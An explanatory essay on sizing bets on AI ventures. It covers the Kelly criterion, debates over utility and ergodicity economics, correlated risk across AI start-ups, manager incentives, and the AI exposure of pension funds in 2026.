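Suppose an investor can back one AI venture after another. Each triples her stake with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses all of it, so on average she gets back 1.2 times her stake. If she stakes everything five times in a row, her average result is 1.2^5, or about 2.5 times her starting wealth. But she loses everything unless all five ventures succeed, which has a probability of 0.4^5, or about 1%. The average is high because in that rare case she ends up with 243 times what she started with.

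If she stakes only a fraction f of her wealth each time, a success multiplies her wealth by 1 + 2f and a failure multiplies it by 1 − f. In a typical run of five ventures, two succeed and three fail. Staking 10% each time multiplies her wealth over that run by 1.2² × 0.9³, a gain of about 5%. Staking 30% multiplies it by 1.6² × 0.7³, a loss of about 12%.

Over many ventures, about 40% succeed, and her wealth grows each round at a compound rate of

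g = 0.4 ln(1 + 2f) + 0.6 ln(1 − f)

where ln is the natural logarithm, which turns the multiplication of gains and losses into addition. Growth is fastest where a slightly larger stake would no longer raise g, which is where 0.8/(1 + 2f) = 0.6/(1 − f). The solution is f = 0.1. This is the Kelly fraction, named after John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs who published the method in 1956.

The table shows what happens to $100 over 100 ventures. Half of all investors would end up with at least the median amount.

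| Stake each round | Growth per round | Median wealth after 100 rounds | Average wealth after 100 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | +0.7% | $209 | $270 |
| 10% | +1.0% | $264 | $724 |
| 20% | +0.1% | $107 | $5,050 |
| 30% | −2.6% | $7 | $33,900 |
| 50% | −12.9% | Less than one cent | $1.4 million |

Larger stakes always raise the average outcome, but beyond 10%, the Kelly fraction, they lower the median. An investor who stakes 30% has only a 24% chance of ending up with more than her original $100. Staking 10% still leaves her with a 24% chance of losing money.

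Ziemba (2016) explains in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* that, for a bet that either wins at fixed odds or loses the whole stake, the Kelly fraction is the average gain divided by the odds. Here it is 20% divided by 2, because a success earns twice the stake. The Kelly stake on a long shot is therefore small even if the average gain is large. Ziemba compares two bets that both gain 14% on average. The Kelly fraction is 14% for the one that wins 57% of the time, but only 2.8% for the one that wins 19% of the time. In a lottery where unpopular numbers offered an average gain of 82.7%, the Kelly stake for someone with $10 million was just 65 one-dollar tickets.

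### Sixty-one people and a biased coin

Victor Haghani was a partner at Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998 after borrowing heavily. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Haghani and Dewey, 2017) describes an experiment in which 61 people, mostly students of economics and finance or young finance professionals, received $25 each and had half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. They knew that it would land heads 60% of the time. They could bet any part of their money on heads or tails, and they kept whatever they had at the end, up to $250. They learned of this limit only when they placed a bet that could take them to it.

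The Kelly fraction for this coin is 20%, so a player following it would start with $5 on heads, then bet $6 after a win or $4 after a loss. In simulations, players who staked a constant fraction between 10% and 20% reached $250 about 95% of the time. Staking 5% or 40% reduced that to about 70%.

Only 21% of the real players reached the limit, even counting everyone who finished with at least $200. Another 28% went bust, and the average payout was $91. Eighteen players bet everything on a single flip, and 41 bet on tails at some point. The average stake was 15%, but many players switched between very small and very large bets, and some raised their stakes after losing. Only five had heard of the Kelly fraction, and two of those did poorly.

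Haghani and Dewey acknowledge that $25 was probably a tiny part of each player's wealth, so players could reasonably take more risk than the formula suggests. That still doesn't justify betting everything, because players couldn't add money and losing the $25 ended the game. The game was worth nearly $240 on average to someone who staked a steady 10% to 20% of their balance on each flip. Betting everything on the first flip reduced its value to at most $150, since the player had a 40% chance of being out immediately.

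The experiment doesn't show how people treat their own savings, and investors never know their odds as exactly as these players did. But if people who know the odds stake too much, investors who have to guess may well do the same.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson objected that not everyone wants the fastest growth. In his 1979 essay *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, he conceded that a Kelly investor would "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me". He still had no reason to invest that way, because he also cared about how much he might lose.

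Economists describe such tastes with a utility function, a formula for how much a person values each level of wealth. The Kelly fraction gives the highest average utility only to someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, for whom each doubling of wealth is equally valuable. Ziemba describes three investors whom Samuelson used as examples: cautious Harriet, Dick, who has logarithmic utility, and bold Tom. Applied to the ventures above, their utility functions lead to very different stakes:

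| Investor | Utility | Best stake | Growth per round | Stakes as if the chance of success were |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harriet | −1/wealth | 4.9% | +0.7% | 37% |
| Dick | Logarithm of wealth | 10% | +1.0% | 40% |
| Tom | Square root of wealth | 20.6% | Just below zero | 47% |

Tom's stake is best for him even though his median wealth slowly shrinks, because he highly values the small chance of becoming very rich. Playing more rounds doesn't change any of these stakes. In an earlier paper, *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson argued that repeating an unacceptable bet doesn't by itself make it acceptable. Someone who would suffer from losing $100 would suffer far more from losing $10,000 in 100 such bets, however unlikely that is.

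The last column illustrates a result from *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2025). Over a long horizon, people with utility functions like these invest as if they were Kelly investors with the wrong odds. Tom and Harriet both know the true odds, but Tom acts as if successes were more common than they are, and Harriet as if they were rarer. Very good or very bad runs become extremely rare as the rounds add up, but they affect wealth so much that they still determine the best stake. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether people should give such rare outcomes so much weight.

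Ziemba, who has used Kelly methods in his own trading, accepts Samuelson's points as theoretically correct. He illustrates one of them with 1,000 simulated investors who each start with $1,000 and make 700 bets, all with an average gain of 14%:

| Result after 700 bets | Full Kelly stakes | Half Kelly stakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Investors who made money | 87% | 95% |
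| Investors with more than 100 times their starting wealth | 17% | 0.1% |
| Worst result | $18 | $145 |

One investor lost 98% of her money on 700 favourable bets without borrowing anything. Ziemba concludes that Kelly methods are still valuable if investors understand the risk and reduce their stakes where necessary. He also quotes Harry Markowitz, a founder of portfolio theory, who advised cautious investors not to stake more than the Kelly fraction, because their wealth would swing more without growing faster in the long run. On this view the Kelly fraction is a maximum, and Harriet can stake less. Tom would still want to stake more, but few people saving for a pension share his tastes.

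The long run can also take more time than any investor has. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* makes this point about risky business ventures. In its example, an investor who stakes 10% has only about a 62% chance of being ahead of one who stakes 5% after 100 of the same ventures. The investor staking 10% would need about 2,300 ventures for a 95% chance, which would take more than 190 years at one venture a month.

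### The dispute over ergodicity economics

In physics, a quantity is ergodic if its average over many parallel cases equals its average over time in a single case. In *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), Ole Peters, a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory, argued that economic theory often assumes this equality where it doesn't hold.

His standard example is a coin that raises a gambler's wealth by 50% on heads and lowers it by 40% on tails. Average wealth across many gamblers grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply a gambler's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over time almost every gambler loses about 5% a round. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018, last revised September 2026), Peters and Adamou say the 5% average gain is relevant only if people can share their results.

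Sharing does change the outcome. Suppose several gamblers each toss their own coin and divide their total wealth equally after every round:

| Gamblers who share | Growth per round |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | −5.1% |
| 2 | −0.2% |
| 3 | +1.6% |
| Very many | Close to +5% |

Peters and Adamou propose that people maximize the long-run growth of their wealth, and that their circumstances explain their attitude to risk. Wealth changes by fixed amounts for someone who lives on wages and has no savings, but by percentages for someone who lives on investments. The two should therefore take different risks even if they have the same personality.

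Most of the criticism concerns this larger claim. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) compares the two approaches for an investor who divides her money between shares and a safe asset. If shares are expected to return 4 percentage points more than the safe asset, with a standard deviation of 20%, maximizing growth means putting everything in shares (0.04 ÷ 0.2² = 1). Standard theory divides that fraction by the investor's aversion to risk, so someone twice as averse as Dick would hold 50% in shares. Toda says ergodicity economics offers no solution for a person who also earns a wage, spends money each year and eventually retires, and that it makes too few testable predictions.

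Peters and Adamou reply that their theory does make a testable prediction. If the way people's wealth grows changes, their apparent taste for risk should change too, and they cite experiments in which it did. Toda had noted that Doctor, Wakker and Wang criticized an earlier experiment of this kind in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020).

In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) argue that ergodicity economics is traditional growth maximization with a new metaphysical justification, and that no general theory of risky choice can leave out psychology. Eleven researchers, including Peters, replied that Ford and Kay had made two mistakes. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay said their criticism was still unanswered.

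An investor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because both sides accept that a person who repeatedly stakes too much will almost certainly end up poor, even if the average outcome looks good. They disagree about whether growth explains how much risk people take. Samuelson's objection is hard to answer, because a teacher who retires in ten years has good reason to care more about those ten years than about the long run.

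### When the odds are a guess

Nobody knows an AI venture's exact chance of success, but that uncertainty doesn't by itself call for a smaller stake. If the true chance is equally likely to be 30% or 50%, the next venture still has a 40% chance of success, and the Kelly fraction remains 10%.

The danger is that the 40% estimate is too high. Suppose the true chance is 40%:

| Estimated chance | Stake | Growth per round |
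| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | Nothing | 0 |
| 40% | 10% | +1.0% |
| 50% | 25% | −1.0% |

An investor who underestimates a venture's chance of success by 10 points misses an opportunity, but one who overestimates it by the same amount steadily loses money. Overestimates are also more likely among the ventures she backs. If she studies 50 ventures and picks the one that looks best, she has probably overestimated its chance. During a boom, everyone's estimates may be too high for the same reason.

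Many investors therefore stake half the Kelly fraction or less. In the example, a 5% stake gives up only about a quarter of the growth and halves the swings. An investor who only half trusts her estimate should also stake about half as much. If she lowers her estimate from 40% to 36.7%, halfway to the 33.3% at which the venture would only break even, the full Kelly stake falls to 5%.

Ziemba describes a trade in share futures for which the full Kelly stake was close to 75% of wealth. He and a colleague suggested a quarter of that because of trading costs and other uncertainties. The fund manager Mohnish Pabrai estimated that an investment in one company had an 80% chance of at least doubling his money and only a 1% chance of losing all of it. The full Kelly stake was 97.5%, but he invested 10% because he had other opportunities and a 1% chance is very hard to tell from a 5% one.

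### Who can sensibly bet everything

A company can bet everything on AI without its owners doing the same. A shareholder who has put 1% of her wealth into a start-up with a 60% chance of failing can lose only that 1%. On the odds above, she should want the company to go ahead, because her stake is well below 10% of her wealth. The founder may have most of her wealth in the company, and the staff depend on it for their wages, so they have reason to be more cautious than other shareholders, even when an executive calls the bet a good one.

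A venture fund spreads its money over many such bets. Suppose a fund puts equal amounts into 30 unrelated ventures with the same odds as before. Its average gain is still 20%, but its chance of losing money falls from 60% for a single venture to about 18%. Its chance of losing everything is less than one in four million.

Returns on real ventures are much more uneven. In 2014 the venture firm Correlation Ventures published results for more than 21,000 American financings between 2004 and 2013. About 65% returned less than investors had put in, and only 4% returned ten times the investment or more. Benedict Evans's *In Praise of Failure* (2016) reports a similar pattern in data from Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture funds. About 6% of investments produced around 60% of the total returns. Venture funds thus depend on a few winners, as the whole stock market does.

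A fund therefore needs a lot of investments to be likely to own a big winner. If it picks at random and the results are independent, the Correlation Ventures figures imply these chances:

| Number of investments | At least one returns 10 times or more | At least one returns 20 times or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 34% | 14% |
| 30 | 71% | 36% |
| 100 | 98% | 78% |

Good venture investors don't pick start-ups at random, so they may need fewer. But the table shows that a saver who backs two or three will most likely own no big winner, so her portfolio is not a small version of a venture fund.

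Committing in stages is another way to make a large bet safer. Suppose a company's entire wealth is $100 million, and a project that costs all of it has a 40% chance of returning $300 million. If the company commits at once, it has a 60% chance of losing everything. Now suppose it can first spend $10 million of the total on a trial that gives the right answer 80% of the time, and spend the other $90 million only if the trial goes well:

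| | Commits at once | Runs a trial first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of losing everything | 60% | 12% |
| Chance of losing only $10 million | None | 56% |
| Chance of success | 40% | 32% |
| Average profit | $20 million | $46 million |

The trial will sometimes lead the company to abandon a project that would have succeeded, but the company gains much more by avoiding most of the failures. An option to wait is valuable for the same reason.

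Venture funds also invest in stages, giving a start-up enough money to reach its next test and then deciding whether to continue. In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (1995), Paul Gompers studied 794 venture-backed companies and found that investors checked on them more often in industries with more research and fewer tangible assets, where money is easier to waste and harder to recover.

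Investing in stages works only if the company learns something before it has spent most of the money. An insurer can do this by trying AI in a few branches first, but a developer that has to reserve computing capacity years ahead may have to commit most of its money before its trial is over.

### AI bets that fail together

A venture fund is safer than its individual ventures only if the ventures fail for separate reasons. AI start-ups can fail for the same reason, for example if customers decide that AI isn't worth its price or investors stop funding the whole industry.

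Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will pay off broadly. Each start-up has a 70% chance of tripling the fund's money if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each start-up still has a 40% chance of success overall and an average gain of 20%, so the fund can't detect the shared risk by looking at each start-up's figures separately.

| Fund of 30 ventures | Unrelated ventures | AI ventures with a shared risk |
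| --- | --- | --- |
| Average gain | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that the fund loses money | 18% | 50% |
| Chance that the fund loses more than half | 0.2% | 41% |

Adding more AI start-ups hardly helps. Even with a thousand, the fund would either roughly double its money or lose about 70% of it. A Kelly investor would put almost all her wealth into the 30 unrelated start-ups, but only about 26% into the fund with a thousand AI start-ups. If she put everything into such an AI fund every round, her wealth would shrink by about 21% a round, even though the fund gains 20% on average.

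Being unsure of the odds matters more when an investor makes many bets at once than when she backs a single venture. An investor who makes one bet at a time can learn from each result before she stakes more, but if she makes 30 at once and has overestimated AI's prospects, the same error affects all 30.

A pension fund can also make the same bet in several parts of its portfolio. Benham and MacLellan, in *AI Exposure Is a Total Portfolio Question*, point out that exposure to AI extends across private equity, private credit, property, infrastructure and bonds as well as shares. If the schoolteacher's fund lists its Alphabet shares, venture stakes and data centre bonds under separate headings, it will look better diversified than it is.

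Not all AI investments rise and fall together. If the price of computing collapses, a neocloud may fail while a software company that rents its chips becomes more profitable. A company's own problems matter too. Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% between October 6 and November 20, 2026, during which time its chief executive, Jensen Huang, abruptly resigned. They jumped 31% on November 23, when the board voted to reinstate him (John, 2026, *'There is no escaping'*). Owning several AI companies would have reduced the risk from any one company's problems, but not the risk that demand for AI falls short of expectations.

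### Staking other people's money

Managers who share in gains but not in losses have a reason to stake more than their clients want. Suppose a manager runs a $100 million fund, receives 20% of any profit, and can invest in the venture that triples the stake with probability 0.4.

| | Stakes 10% of the fund | Stakes all of the fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager's average fee | $1.6 million | $16 million |
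| Clients' average profit after the fee | $0.4 million | $4 million |
| Clients' loss if the venture fails | $10 million | $100 million |

The fee is nominally a fifth of the profit, but the manager gets four-fifths on average because she takes part of every gain while the clients bear every loss. If the chance of success were only 30%, staking the whole fund would lose the clients money on average but still earn her an average fee of $12 million.

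Most managers have some reason to limit risk. They may have their own savings in the fund, and a manager who loses everything will struggle to raise another fund. Many venture funds also calculate the partners' share of profits on the fund as a whole, so failed investments reduce what the partners earn from successful ones. Spreading the money over many ventures doesn't remove the conflict if all of them depend on AI, since the partners would still share a large gain and bear little of a large loss.

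Borrowers can face a similar temptation. A company's owners have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested but don't have to repay the company's debts themselves. In *Bubbles and Crises* (2000), the economists Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale showed how this can raise the price of a risky asset above its fundamental value.

Suppose an asset will pay either $200 or $50, with even odds, and safe investments earn nothing. The asset is worth $125 to someone who spends her own money and cares only about the average. Suppose instead that buyers can borrow the whole price without interest, and if the asset pays less than they owe, they can give the lender what it pays and owe nothing more. A buyer who pays $150 gains $50 if the asset pays $200 and loses nothing if it pays $50. Buyers therefore bid the price up to $200, and the lender loses $150 half the time. If the asset instead pays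 $240 or $10, it is still worth $125 on average, but buyers will bid up to $240. The riskier asset sells for more because the lender bears the extra loss.

Allen and Gale assume that lenders can't see how risky their borrowers' investments are and that the supply of the risky asset is fixed. Neither assumption fits AI very well. Lenders to neoclouds know that their money is going into chips, and they demanded much higher yields from CoreWeave in October 2026. The supply of computing can grow, because high prices lead companies to build more of it. Alphabet's shareholders also have so much to lose that limited liability gives them little reason to gamble.

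The temptation is greatest for a company that is close to failing. Suppose a neocloud owes $100 million and has only $80 million left. If it shuts down, its owners get nothing. If it stakes the $80 million on a project with a 20% chance of tripling the money, the owners have a 20% chance of keeping $140 million. The lenders, who could have recovered $80 million, have an 80% chance of getting nothing. For this reason, loan agreements often restrict what a borrower may do with its money.

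### What pension funds did in 2026

John reports an estimate by the Equable Institute, a pension research nonprofit, that American state and local pension funds had $578 billion to $707 billion in AI-related companies at the end of June 2026, or 9% to 11% of their assets. About 85% of that was in 15 companies, and the exposure probably comes largely from index investing, according to Chief Investment Officer's *When Tech Firms’ AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions’*. Among the large funds, Colorado's public employees' fund had the highest share, at 18.7% of its assets. These estimates leave out much of what the funds hold through private companies and loans.

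Florida's $233 billion pension fund sold $3.4 billion of shares at the end of October and moved the money into bonds and similar assets, according to *Florida's pension sells $3.4B of stocks over AI concentration fears* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chris Spencer, who heads the board that runs the fund, cited the growing concentration of risk in a few AI and technology companies and those companies' increasing debt. He called the sale "aptly timed" because AI shares fell the next month.

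The sale was only about 1.5% of the fund. Equable had put Florida's AI holdings at $26.3 billion in June, and Spencer didn't say which shares the fund had sold. If it sold a cross-section of its shares, about $0.5 billion of them were AI holdings. The S&P 500 fell 3.1% in November, so if the shares it sold fell as much as the index, the sale saved the fund about $105 million, or less than 0.05% of its assets. If hyperscalers issued the new bonds, those may bring back some of the risk.

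CalPERS, the Californian public employees' fund, made a larger change to a single holding. John reports that it cut its Nvidia holding from about 76.4 million shares at the end of 2025 to 46.1 million at the end of June 2026, but gives no reason for the sale. The fund may have been worried about concentration, or it may have sold simply because a price rise had made the holding too large. The remaining shares would have lost about $5.2 billion between Nvidia's October peak and its November low, which is less than 1% of the fund's assets.

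Some funds elsewhere went further and held a smaller share of their money in American stocks than global indexes do. They included Australian Retirement Trust, La Caisse in Canada and Britain's People's Pension, according to 金融界's October summary of a Financial Times investigation. Stenlund (2026) reports in *Pensionsjättar minskar exponeringen mot USA* that several large funds had reduced their exposure to American stocks during the year. The funds worried that a global index, which is supposed to spread risk across countries and industries, was increasingly a bet on one group of companies, but they mostly weren't rejecting AI.

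The research firm Create-Research and the asset manager Amundi surveyed 167 pension institutions with €4.7 trillion between May and September 2026. According to 华尔街见闻, about three-quarters had moved up to 10% of their assets out of the United States, which could include very small moves. The institutions also had other reasons for moving money, including the American government's deficits and policies. Amundi sells funds that invest in the European and emerging markets where much of the money was going.

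*担忧集中度风险，大型养老金计划减持AI投资* (新浪, 2026) reports that Ohio's retirement fund for school employees, which has more than $20 billion, planned a full review of its AI exposure in October. Anthony Randazzo, Equable's director, told Fortune that many trustees don't know their funds' full exposure, so they can't reduce it quickly. He also sees no obvious strategy that would protect a fund from a long AI-related fall in markets.

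Randazzo, in *The Same Bet, A Thousand Times*, also says the largest state systems have ended up clustered in the same bets. On average, American public funds had 81.2% of the money they needed to pay promised pensions at the end of 2025, and Equable expected 85% by the end of 2026. If the AI-related shares lost half their value and nothing else changed, the funds would lose about 5% of their assets, and the expected funding level would drop from 85% to about 81%.

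In many places, the school or city that employs a pension fund's members has to make up any shortfall in the fund. If a schoolteacher's pension fund loses money on AI, her pension may be safe while her school covers the loss from its budget.
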